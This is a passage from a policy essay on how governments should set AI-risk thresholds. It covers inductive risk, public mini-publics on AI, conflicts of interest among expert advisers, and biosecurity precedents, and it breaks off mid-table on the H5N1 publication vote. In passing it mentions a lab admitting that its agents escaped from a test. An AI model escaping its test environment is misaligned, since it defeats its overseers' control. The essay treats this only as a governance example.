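The right to a say doesn't depend on knowledge like this. Villagers below a dam have a claim to be heard about how full it should be, even if none of them understands hydraulics. Some philosophers of science also think it is impossible to keep the villagers' values out of the engineers' calculations.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is the problem of inductive risk introduced earlier.

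In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) showed that such decisions also arise long before a study's conclusion. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of pathologists examined liver slides from the same dioxin-fed rats and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it harmless risks people's health. Someone testing an AI model faces the same choice when the model completes most of a dangerous task but fails at the end.

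The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let whoever is responsible for the decision choose the threshold for acting.

The arithmetic shows what this leaves for others to decide. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. The precaution saves p × L on average, so it is worth taking when

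p > C/L

In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Whether that disagreement matters depends on C/L:

| C/L | Advice if the risk is 3% | Advice if the risk is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 1% | Act | Don't act |
| 5% | Don't act | Don't act |

The two estimates lead to different advice only when C/L is between 0.38% and 3%. Outside that range, a minister can decide without knowing which group is right.

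Economists can estimate much of C, but L depends heavily on values. Someone who counts only people alive today will put the loss from extinction far lower than someone who also counts the future generations who would never be born. The rule itself reflects a moral choice, because it treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size, and many people would sacrifice more to avoid an irreversible loss. The rule also ignores who bears the losses. A pause in AI development, for example, might do the most harm to patients waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find.

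Precautions also rarely remove a risk completely, and one that removes only a fraction f of it raises the threshold to C/(f × L). If C/L is 0.1% and f is one-tenth, the threshold is 1%, and the experts' disagreement matters again. How well a precaution works is a factual question, and experts may disagree about that too.

The same arithmetic applies on a smaller scale to the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario, described earlier. Better safeguards cut the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by 0.85 percentage points. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion, which makes the safeguards worth up to $8.5 billion a year. Biologists' expertise can't determine whether to use that value or $1 million a life, which would make the safeguards worth only up to $850 million a year.

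Jeffrey's division of labour would make it harder for advisers to become the stealth advocates Pielke objects to, but the division is never complete. Rudner had pointed out that a scientist who reports 3% must first decide that the evidence for 3% is good enough. Jeffrey could answer that holding a degree of belief doesn't require accepting any claim about it. Douglas's rat example is harder to answer, because every probability rests on many small decisions like the pathologists', and few of them appear in the final report. Advisers can at least name the decisions that most affected the result and show how different choices would have changed it.

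### Whose values

A public vote on every borderline slide would halt research. Cairns, in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem*, suggests letting the public control definitions and scientists apply them. The World Health Organization described a flu pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses" until May 2009, when it dropped those words. The WHO says it changed a description and had never defined the term that way. In June its director-general decided in private, with a committee of 15 experts, to declare swine flu a pandemic, which prompted governments to carry out emergency plans against a mostly mild illness.

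If the WHO's member states had agreed beforehand how deadly an outbreak must be to count as a pandemic, scientists could have judged on their own whether swine flu qualified. For AI, the important definition is the level of capability that triggers extra safeguards, and companies now mostly set that level themselves. A government could let the public help set it and leave the testing to specialists.

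Philosophers disagree about how to find out what the public values. Cairns describes Andrew Schroeder's view that scientists should use the values most people hold, which they can often learn from existing surveys. Zeynep Pamuk prefers "science courts", in which experts argue opposing sides before a jury of citizens, who then discuss the matter and decide.

### What polls and consultations can show

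If surveys are enough to establish what the public thinks, part of the American public's view is already known. AP-NORC (October 2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data (November 2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in each.

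The direction of opinion therefore seems solid, but its strength depends on how the question is asked. Quinnipiac's 73% includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Asked about possible problems one at a time, 63% said they were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When they were asked to choose up to two policy priorities, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of the choices, well behind privacy. Most people picked two, so about 40% of respondents chose it.

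Neither figure shows what people would give up to be safer. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept slower medical progress or higher prices in return for a lower risk, but most would be answering within seconds a question they had probably never considered.

Consultations give people longer to answer, but the respondents are self-selected. When the Food Standards Agency consulted the whole UK about lifting the sheep controls, it received 15 responses in 12 weeks, mostly from organisations. That was adequate for a technical question about food safety, but it would be a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk the public will tolerate. It can also be hard to tell what a consultation changed. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) describes the hearings, seminars and 85 amendments involved in developing Brazil's AI bill, and concludes that it is unclear whether public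 comments influenced it.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A mini-public is meant to avoid both problems. The organisers choose a small group by lot to resemble the population, and its members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, which Petit and Oleart observed (*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, 2026). The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held another in 2025. A third met this spring in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

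| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Snohomish County, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 | 29 |
| Selection | By lot | Weighted lottery among 177 volunteers, after letters to 7,000 people | People who answered one of thousands of letters, chosen to match the county's population |
| Length | Three weekends | Two weekends | Three weekends |
| Evidence | Presentations, including demonstrations of AI products | AI and policy specialists, two members of parliament | Professors, AI company leaders, a journalist, a former prime minister of Norway |
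| Result | Nine messages, including that AI should help workers and not replace them | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a levy on providers whose AI destroys jobs | 35 recommendations, including human final decisions and an oversight board |
| Government's role | Organised the panel and presented its results to decision-makers | Did not commission it | Council members sponsored it and promised to consider the results |

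None of these groups was asked about catastrophic risk. The Snohomish assembly discussed only how the county itself should use AI. In Switzerland, none of the 20 proposals deals directly with AI that people can't control, although 63% of those surveyed were very worried about it. In their introduction, the members do ask for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions alone.

The Snohomish assembly showed that ordinary people can discuss a threshold sensibly. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, and others argued for 5%. They didn't need to know how the systems worked to decide how much error their neighbours should have to put up with. The assembly adopted only recommendations with at least 80% support, so it did not adopt a proposal that AI should not replace whole departments, which got 79%. That is one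 vote short if all 29 members voted.

Governments often do less with citizens' recommendations than the participants hope. Jared Mead, a Snohomish County council member, said the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it just filed the recommendations away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). In France, 150 citizens produced 149 climate proposals after the president promised to pass them on "without a filter". According to Ter-Minassian, the government then weakened several important ones.

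The public's advice can be easier to use when the question is narrower. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute held citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester on whether AI should have to explain its decisions. Jurors generally wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice, but in medicine they cared more about accuracy. The regulator drew on their views in guidance it published the next year. An Irish parliamentary committee now wants a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

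### Who writes the briefing

People who know little about a subject depend on whoever explains it to them. Petit and Oleart accuse the Belgian panel of "citizenwashing". By this they mean that the organisers framed the subject so that the citizens would end up supporting existing policy, which technology companies had helped to shape. They compare the panel's presentation of AI to a trade show. The timing supports part of their complaint, because EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, four days before the panel's results went to decision-makers.

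But citizens might agree with a policy because they like it, and Petit and Oleart had no similar panel with a different briefing for comparison. The Belgian panel also did not fully agree with EU policy. According to Press Club Brussels, its members were worried about deepfakes and AI's environmental effects, and felt the Act did not cover them well enough.

The Swiss assembly deserves similar scrutiny. The EPFL AI Center organised it and paid part of the cost, and one of the centre's professors gave the opening lecture and spoke again the next day. By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average, though they may have had good reasons to change their minds. They also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one possible recipient. Members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people who have heard mainly one account of a subject will find it hard to notice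 what it leaves out.

The dispute in Snohomish was over what members could discuss. Jessica Rhodes, a member who worried about data centres, said the facilitators kept steering the group back to the set question. The organisers replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators eventually agreed to add as an appendix. Several members would also have liked to question county employees, but none spoke to the assembly because the county wanted to protect the assembly's independence.

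Pamuk's science courts would help with the briefing, since each side's experts would have a reason to point out what the other side omitted. Organisers could also let panel members call their own witnesses. On catastrophic risk, a fair panel would hear from someone like Bengio and someone like Narayanan, and then say how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify a given precaution.

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont raises an objection to mini-publics that would apply even if their members were perfectly briefed. Petit and Oleart quote her argument that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". Everyone outside the mini-public would have to accept the conclusions of a few dozen strangers who had heard evidence they hadn't. This is a strong argument against giving a mini-public the final decision, but a much weaker one against letting it advise an elected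 government that voters can remove.

### How far to extend the invitation

Some critics would keep the public out of AI policy because most people don't understand the technology. In the Swiss survey, 53% said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI. Ter-Minassian sets out the philosopher Étienne Klein's argument that a majority can't vote a scientific claim true. Klein is right, and this is a good reason not to ask a random sample of citizens whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it doesn't show that they can't say how much risk they would accept. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, would have the public define values and priorities and leave technical implementation to experts. Rose works at IBM and used to work at Meta, and companies might welcome that arrangement, because implementation involves many hidden value judgements, which citizens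 would also need some way to question.

Collins and Evans's warning against extending expertise without limit applies here, because being affected by AI doesn't make someone an expert on it. The sheep farmers had spent their lives with sheep, and the AIDS activists had experience of the disease and years of study. Someone invited by post to join a mini-public may have no comparable experience or study. Collins and Evans would still give that person a political say, so their warning isn't an objection to mini-publics that stick to questions of value.

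Wynne replied to them in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that the public should also help decide what the question is. If officials have already declared AI risk a technical problem, they will invite citizens only to comment on the experts' answer. Rhodes had a similar complaint in Snohomish. Wynne's reply is persuasive, but the organisers also had a point, because a group free to discuss anything over three weekends may not give the council an answer it can use.

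Deciding who counts as affected is harder when the risk is global. If an AI system built in California could kill people everywhere, a British citizens' assembly would leave out more than 99% of the people at risk, along with everyone not yet born. The UN sought members from every region for its AI panel, but it chose experts. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for citizens from around the world to have a place in international AI governance. Harms and benefits also vary between countries, and people with few doctors may lose more from a delay in medical AI than people with many.

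None of this justifies leaving the decision to a few companies, whose staff are an even smaller share of the people at risk. Governments could put the same question, with the same evidence, to mini-publics in several countries. If the members in Kenya, Brazil and Germany all thought a 0.1% chance of extinction justified a particular precaution, their governments could agree to take it without settling whether the true risk was 3% or 0.38%.

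## How far conflicts of interest distort advice, and what controls them

A mini-public that decides how much risk to accept still needs someone to estimate that risk, and many of the people who know most about it work for AI companies. They have a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias their judgement, whether or not it does. There is little direct evidence on how far such stakes distort advice about AI. Medicine has much more, because companies fund a lot of its research and thousands of published trials name their sponsors.

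### Company money in medical research

Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

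Some of this gap may be innocent, since companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs they already have reason to think are good. But Cochrane also found that a study's conclusions matched its own results less often when a company had sponsored it, which the choice of promising drugs can't explain. That finding rests on only six papers.

The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual quality checks. They were as good at randomly assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at "blinding", which means hiding who got which treatment. But bias can enter before these steps, for example when a company tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival's.

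A frontier lab's safety report could have the same fault even if the lab ran every test well, because the lab may have chosen which tests to run, which results to publish and how to describe them. An official should read the test results separately from the lab's summary and ask what the lab didn't test.

### Votes on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 with the members' financial interests. The odds of voting in the sponsor's favor were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the drug's sponsor as for members with no ties, and almost five times as high for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Members with ties to both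 the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

If a member with no conflicts votes for the sponsor 60% of the time, these odds imply that a member with ties only to the sponsor does so about 69% of the time, and a member of the sponsor's advisory board about 88%. Money may not explain all of the difference, because companies may invite people who already like their drugs onto their boards.

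Multiple ties may have mattered less because someone who works for several rivals gains little when one of them wins. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* describes a similar pattern in a survey of 124 reviews of blood-pressure drugs, where ties to just one company were associated with favourable conclusions.

An adviser who consults for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may still have a conflict of interest, because ties to several companies offset each other only when the companies' interests conflict. The drug committees were judging one company's product, so ties to its rivals offset ties to that company. But if a government asks whether to license all frontier models, the three companies may want the same answer, and the adviser's ties would then reinforce each other.

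A biased vote also doesn't necessarily change a committee's decision. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported on research in which members' conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result. If the members of an 11-member committee vote independently, each with a 60% chance of voting yes, the first ten will split evenly about 20% of the time. The last vote matters only in those cases, so a conflict of interest that raises the last member's chance of voting yes from 60% to 69% changes the outcome only about 2% of the time. But this calculation leaves out members' influence on one another in discussion, and an AI panel that writes a report by consensus may never vote.

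### Why declaring an interest can backfire

Most organisations respond to conflicts of interest by asking advisers to disclose them, so that listeners can make allowances. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether this works.

Researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators and showed them six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and guessed its value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the experiment, a note in large bold type disclosed this conflict to the estimators, but in another they were not told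 about it.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led conflicted advisers to inflate their advice by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but by less than $2.50, a difference that chance could explain. Their guesses became less accurate and they seem to have earned less money, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

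The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pulled the average up. Individual guesses missed by more. Cain's later doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment with 261 people that used local house prices, which participants could judge better than the jars. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

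Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure makes advice worse. Advisers may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have warned the listener, and they may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount the advice. Listeners struggle to discount enough even when they know someone is manipulating them. In another experiment in Cain's thesis, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. The suggestions swayed their answers, and warning them that the figure came from someone who wanted a high or a low answer made no significant difference.

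In other researchers' experiments, disclosure reduced bias because advisers had reputations to protect, listeners could punish bad advice, or professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) discuss these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and reply that the experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas most biased advisers in real life believe what they say. Cain is defending his own finding, but the reply applies well to AI. A lab researcher who underestimates a danger is probably sincere, and an official may wait years to find out whether the advice was bad.

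Disclosure can also pressure the listener. Cain and Banker describe studies in which people felt obliged to follow advice they distrusted, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. A minister who has just heard a lab executive declare a large shareholding should therefore decide after the executive has left.

### Which way each interest pushes

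Lab employees usually have the largest financial stakes. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI staff had sold about $6.6 billion of their shares. Such stakes push staff to be reassuring when a government asks whether their lab's new model is safe, because a delayed release costs money. They also push staff to exaggerate when it asks how capable the next model will be, because investors pay more for shares when they expect better models.

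A lab's interests could lead it to favor or oppose regulation. A safety rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.5% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a rival with $100 million. The larger company might gain from exaggerating the danger if this led to rules its rivals couldn't afford. Critics suspected such a motive when Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. But Altman also said the rules should not hold back smaller companies, which doesn't fit that theory well. An official can learn more by asking what a proposed rule would cost the lab than by guessing at its motives.

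University researchers may depend on the same companies for grants, computing time and their students' future jobs, which gives them a reason not to offend those companies. In *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also reported that industry researchers had co-written 38% of the papers at leading AI conferences. By Stanford University's count, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. Academics who get no company money have a reason to stress the dangers of corporate control, since that strengthens the case for public research funding.

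Many AI safety groups rely on philanthropy. Their biggest donor has been Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that it was also funding fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Organisations that depend on such grants have an interest in concluding that the danger is large. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the donor's interest harder to judge. Critics who focus on present harms have donors too. Timnit Gebru's institute started in 2021 with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others, and would find it harder to raise funds if those harms seemed minor.

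Advisers feel pressure to protect their reputations by standing by what they have said, whether they warned of extinction or dismissed the risk. People who sell or promote forecasting stand to gain when governments give forecasters more weight.

Governments aren't neutral about the advice they receive either. The United States wants its companies to stay ahead of China's, which gives it a reason to play down any danger that would justify slowing them. But it also restricts exports of advanced chips, which is easier to defend if AI looks dangerous. A country with no frontier lab loses less from strict rules on foreign labs, unless it hopes to attract their data centres.

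Even people who speak for the public can have ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received drug-company money. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed anyone's vote. But a government that invites a charity to speak for people affected by AI should ask who funds it.

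### When someone speaks against their own interest

Because interests push in known directions, a statement that goes against one is stronger evidence than a statement that serves it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and can ask either a lab employee or a safety campaigner. As an invented example, say the employee would report a real danger 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The campaigner would report a real danger 95% of the time but raise a false alarm 50% of the time. The official's estimate of the danger should then change as follows:

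| Speaker | If they call the model dangerous | If they call it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | Rises to 75% | Falls to 10% |
| Safety campaigner | Rises to 32% | Falls to 2% |

A warning is much stronger evidence when it comes from the employee than from the campaigner, while a reassurance is stronger evidence when it comes from the campaigner. This holds even if both are honest, as long as the employee is slower to see danger.

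This reasoning works only if the official knows which advice would benefit the adviser. Daniel Kokotajlo was plainly acting against his financial interest when he risked his shares to stay free to criticise OpenAI. A chief executive's warning about AI in general is harder to interpret, since it might attract investors or burden rivals. A warning that the company's own model has a specific fault is much more credible.

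People can also exploit the effect by making a small admission so that listeners will believe them on larger matters. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings seemed more credible afterwards, at least for a while. So when a lab admits that its agents escaped from a test, an official should believe the admission but still check the lab's assurance that it has fixed the problem.

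### Keeping interested people out, or sending them out of the room

The simplest control is to exclude anyone with a serious conflict. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, comes close to this. Under the *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), in force since May 2025, people who currently work for a drug company, advise it on general matters or own its shares generally can't take part in the agency's work. Former employees and consultants face restrictions for three years. A member who intends to take a company job must tell the agency at once and stop work.

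Excluding people with conflicts of interest from a panel removes their votes and their influence on colleagues, but their companies can still influence the evidence the panel uses. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the UN's AI panel warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

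A milder control is recusal, in which a conflicted adviser stays on the committee but leaves the room when it discusses items that affect their interests. It suits medicine, where an expert with ties to a diabetes drug can safely help assess a cancer drug. An AI panel's agenda is harder to divide this way. A Google researcher could leave while the other members discuss Gemini, but a recommendation on testing, liability or open-weight models would affect Google too.

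### Declarations, public and private

Some organisations publish advisers' interests and others review them in private. EMA posts every expert's declaration online with their CV, so a journalist or a rival company can look for omissions. Publication may also discourage people from acquiring conflicts. The coin-jar experiment could not detect this effect because the researchers assigned the conflicts.

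How well declarations reveal conflicts of interest depends on what the form covers. Kanter and Mankowitz found that the FDA's form covers ties to advocacy groups only under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form. A form for AI advisers should ask explicitly about shares and options, consulting, free computing credits, grants, fellowships, a spouse's employer and job applications.

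People may disclose more if the review is confidential, particularly about their families' finances, but outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were strict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses this method. According to IPCC (2018), its conflicts committee reviewed 45 forms from senior officials in 2013 and found no conflicts, though it asked one person for more detail. Some committee members had earlier worried that the forms contained little information. Most committee members are elected IPCC leaders, who have to step aside when their own cases come up.

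WHO's *Declaration of interests* requires its expert advisers to disclose any actual or apparent conflict. Under WHO's guidelines, staff keep the forms confidential but disclose the relevant interests at meetings and in reports. For committees that develop technical standards, they also publish the names and short biographies of proposed members and give the public at least two weeks to report anything the candidates left out. This public notice takes little effort and would suit AI well, since many people in the field know who has worked for whom.

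### Balancing opinions

A panel can also include people with opposing interests or views and let them check one another. IPCC (2024) defines a conflict of interest as a chance of direct, material gain from what a report says, and treats a strongly held view as only a "bias". The IPCC manages conflicts through disclosure and, where necessary, exclusion, and manages bias by choosing author teams with a range of perspectives. By this standard, a panel would have reason to exclude Yoshua Bengio if he had a large shareholding in a lab, but not because he believes AI could escape control.

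WHO is stricter about opinions. It says that leading an organisation with a fixed public position on the question may count as an interest, because the leader could be expected to defend that position. That seems right for AI, where the head of a campaign to pause development and the head of an industry lobby would both find it hard to sign a report that contradicted their organisation's position.

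Balancing an advisory panel doesn't work when the people who choose its members also decide which opinions need balancing. *Drivers of the opioid crisis* examined guidelines on prescribing opioid painkillers and found signs that the organisers of six had left out people likely to disagree, a practice called "panel stacking". Fewer than 10% of those panels' members had expertise in addiction. A panel of AI engineers from rival companies might look balanced because its members constantly argue, even though none of them would benefit from strict regulation.

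### Hearing insiders without giving them a vote

When only a few people have the necessary knowledge and all of them have conflicts, EMA can invite one as an "expert witness", who gives written or oral evidence but can't join the committee's discussions or help write its conclusions. The witness attends the meeting only while the company is present, and the company can ask questions. WHO similarly lets industry representatives present their views as spokespeople, but doesn't treat them as independent experts.

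This control is the most promising one for AI because it gives a panel access to what lab staff know without letting them choose the wording. It can still go wrong. In 2015 an FDA committee considered a drug from Sprout Pharmaceuticals for low sexual desire in women. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* notes that many speakers who supported approval at the public hearing had received money from Sprout, such as travel funding, or belonged to groups in a coalition campaigning for it. Witnesses should therefore declare their interests as fully as members do. An AI panel also needs to choose some witnesses itself, since a company would probably send its most reassuring employee.

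### Four sets of rules

In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advisory committees to have a fairly balanced membership and to hold mostly open meetings. Separate ethics laws cover most personal conflicts and bar expert members from advising on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. Those laws do not apply to members appointed as "representatives" of an industry or other group, because they are expected to take its side. In 2004, Congress's auditors found that some agencies were appointing people as representatives when their role was to give expert advice, which spared them the ethics checks. The balance requirement did not stop the White House from filling its science council almost entirely with technology executives.

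| | EMA | WHO | IPCC | US federal committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee of an affected company | Cannot be a member, but can be a witness | Staff decide case by case, from full participation to exclusion | Must declare it, and may stay with an unresolved conflict only in exceptional cases | Expert members may need a waiver, but industry representatives do not |
| Past interests | Former jobs and consulting restrict a member for three years | Count for four years | Do not count once they have expired | A former employer can raise doubts for a year |
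| What the public sees | Every declaration and CV | A summary of relevant interests | Only the conflicts it decides to tolerate | Forms are mostly confidential, and publication of waivers varies |
| Strong opinions | Not covered | Sometimes count as an interest | Balanced across the author team | Balanced across the committee |

Waivers can weaken a strict rule without anyone noticing. Kanter and Mankowitz report that the FDA issues one type of waiver, for ties that might only look improper, at 27% of meetings and has never published any of them. The IPCC does better because it must disclose both the conflict and its reasons when it lets an author stay because their contribution is unique.

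### What strict exclusion would cost

These rules work only if enough good experts remain once those with conflicts are excluded. That is usually true in medicine, where many doctors have no ties to a given company and regulators can demand its trial data. Even there, EFA (2025), a European federation of allergy and asthma patients' groups, warned that the new EMA rules could exclude patients merely because they had also advised companies on what patients need. EFPIA (2024), which represents the drug industry, stressed the importance of expertise in its response to the rules. Both organisations have an interest in looser rules, but strict rules do risk excluding needed expertise, and the risk is greater in AI because a few companies hold so much of the knowledge.

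*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured a trade-off of this kind at the US National Institutes of Health, where scientists judge one another's grant applications. Reviewers were more biased about projects in their own area but also better informed about them, and their knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Choosing only impartial reviewers could therefore have made decisions worse. But Li's reviewers were favouring their own field, and had much less to gain than an AI lab employee with valuable shares.

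Whether knowledge outweighs bias also depends on how many people the government asks. An adviser's average squared error is

bias² + variance

where bias is how far the adviser is off on average and variance measures the random scatter around that. Suppose insiders underestimate a risk by 10 points on average, with a typical random error of 5. Outsiders have no bias but a typical random error of 15. The squared error is 100 + 25 = 125 for one insider and 225 for one outsider, so an official who can consult only one person should choose the insider.

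If the official averages the estimates of ten people from one group, and their random errors are independent, the variance is divided by ten but any shared bias remains. The insiders' squared error falls only to 102.5, while the outsiders' falls to 22.5. A panel of insiders therefore loses most of the benefit of averaging. Real outsiders also share some biases, as the self-selection among safety researchers showed, so their advantage would be smaller than this.

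This is a good reason to use insiders as witnesses and have a panel made up mostly of disinterested people write the conclusions. The outsiders should make smaller random errors once they have heard what the insiders know, and the insiders' common bias would affect the report less. But the panel would need members who can tell when a lab's witness is avoiding a question. Former lab researchers who have sold their shares are obvious candidates. If a government copied EMA's three-year restriction, these researchers could not help assess their former employer's models until their technical knowledge was badly out of date. A shorter restriction, together with a public declaration and a ban on chairing the panel, would make better use of them.

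## What biosecurity panels show about advisers who judge their own field

Biologists have argued for fifty years over who should judge dangerous experiments. Many of these experiments are dual-use, meaning their results can be used for good or harm. A study of how a flu virus spreads, for example, might help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. The scientists who can best estimate the danger mostly do the same kind of research, so strict rules would mean fewer grants and papers for them. Some of the evidence is also unsafe to publish because it could help an attacker. Governments that want advice on advanced AI face both problems, so biosecurity is a closer comparison than drug approval.

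### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, some of whom had helped invent the technique, asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, and to keep postponing the riskiest ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biology, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

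Many biologists remember Asilomar as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, present it as a model for researchers who want safer laboratories today. The scientists at Asilomar accepted a delay to their own work, and the feared disasters did not follow.

But the organisers had confined the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The public got a say later, but only locally. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for this research in 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents to look into it. Some scientists had feared that ordinary people would ban such work, but the board spent months hearing from both sides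 and then let it go ahead, with somewhat stricter safeguards than NIH required.

### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year two teams altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other, which used a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

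The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts set up in 2005, whether journals should print studies of the H5N1 flu virus. In December 2011 the board advised publishing the general findings, so that the world would know H5N1 could start a pandemic, but leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

This advice depended on a way to send the missing details to the health officials and scientists who needed them. NIH later concluded that nobody could set one up quickly, if at all. In February 2012 the authors presented unpublished data at a WHO meeting, and the group favoured full publication. The authors then revised their papers, and the board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March, when it received a classified security briefing.

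NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the result. The board unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific corrections. The two sides disagreed about the facts as well as the policy:

| | The 12 who favoured publishing Fouchier's paper | The 6 who opposed it |
|---|---|---|
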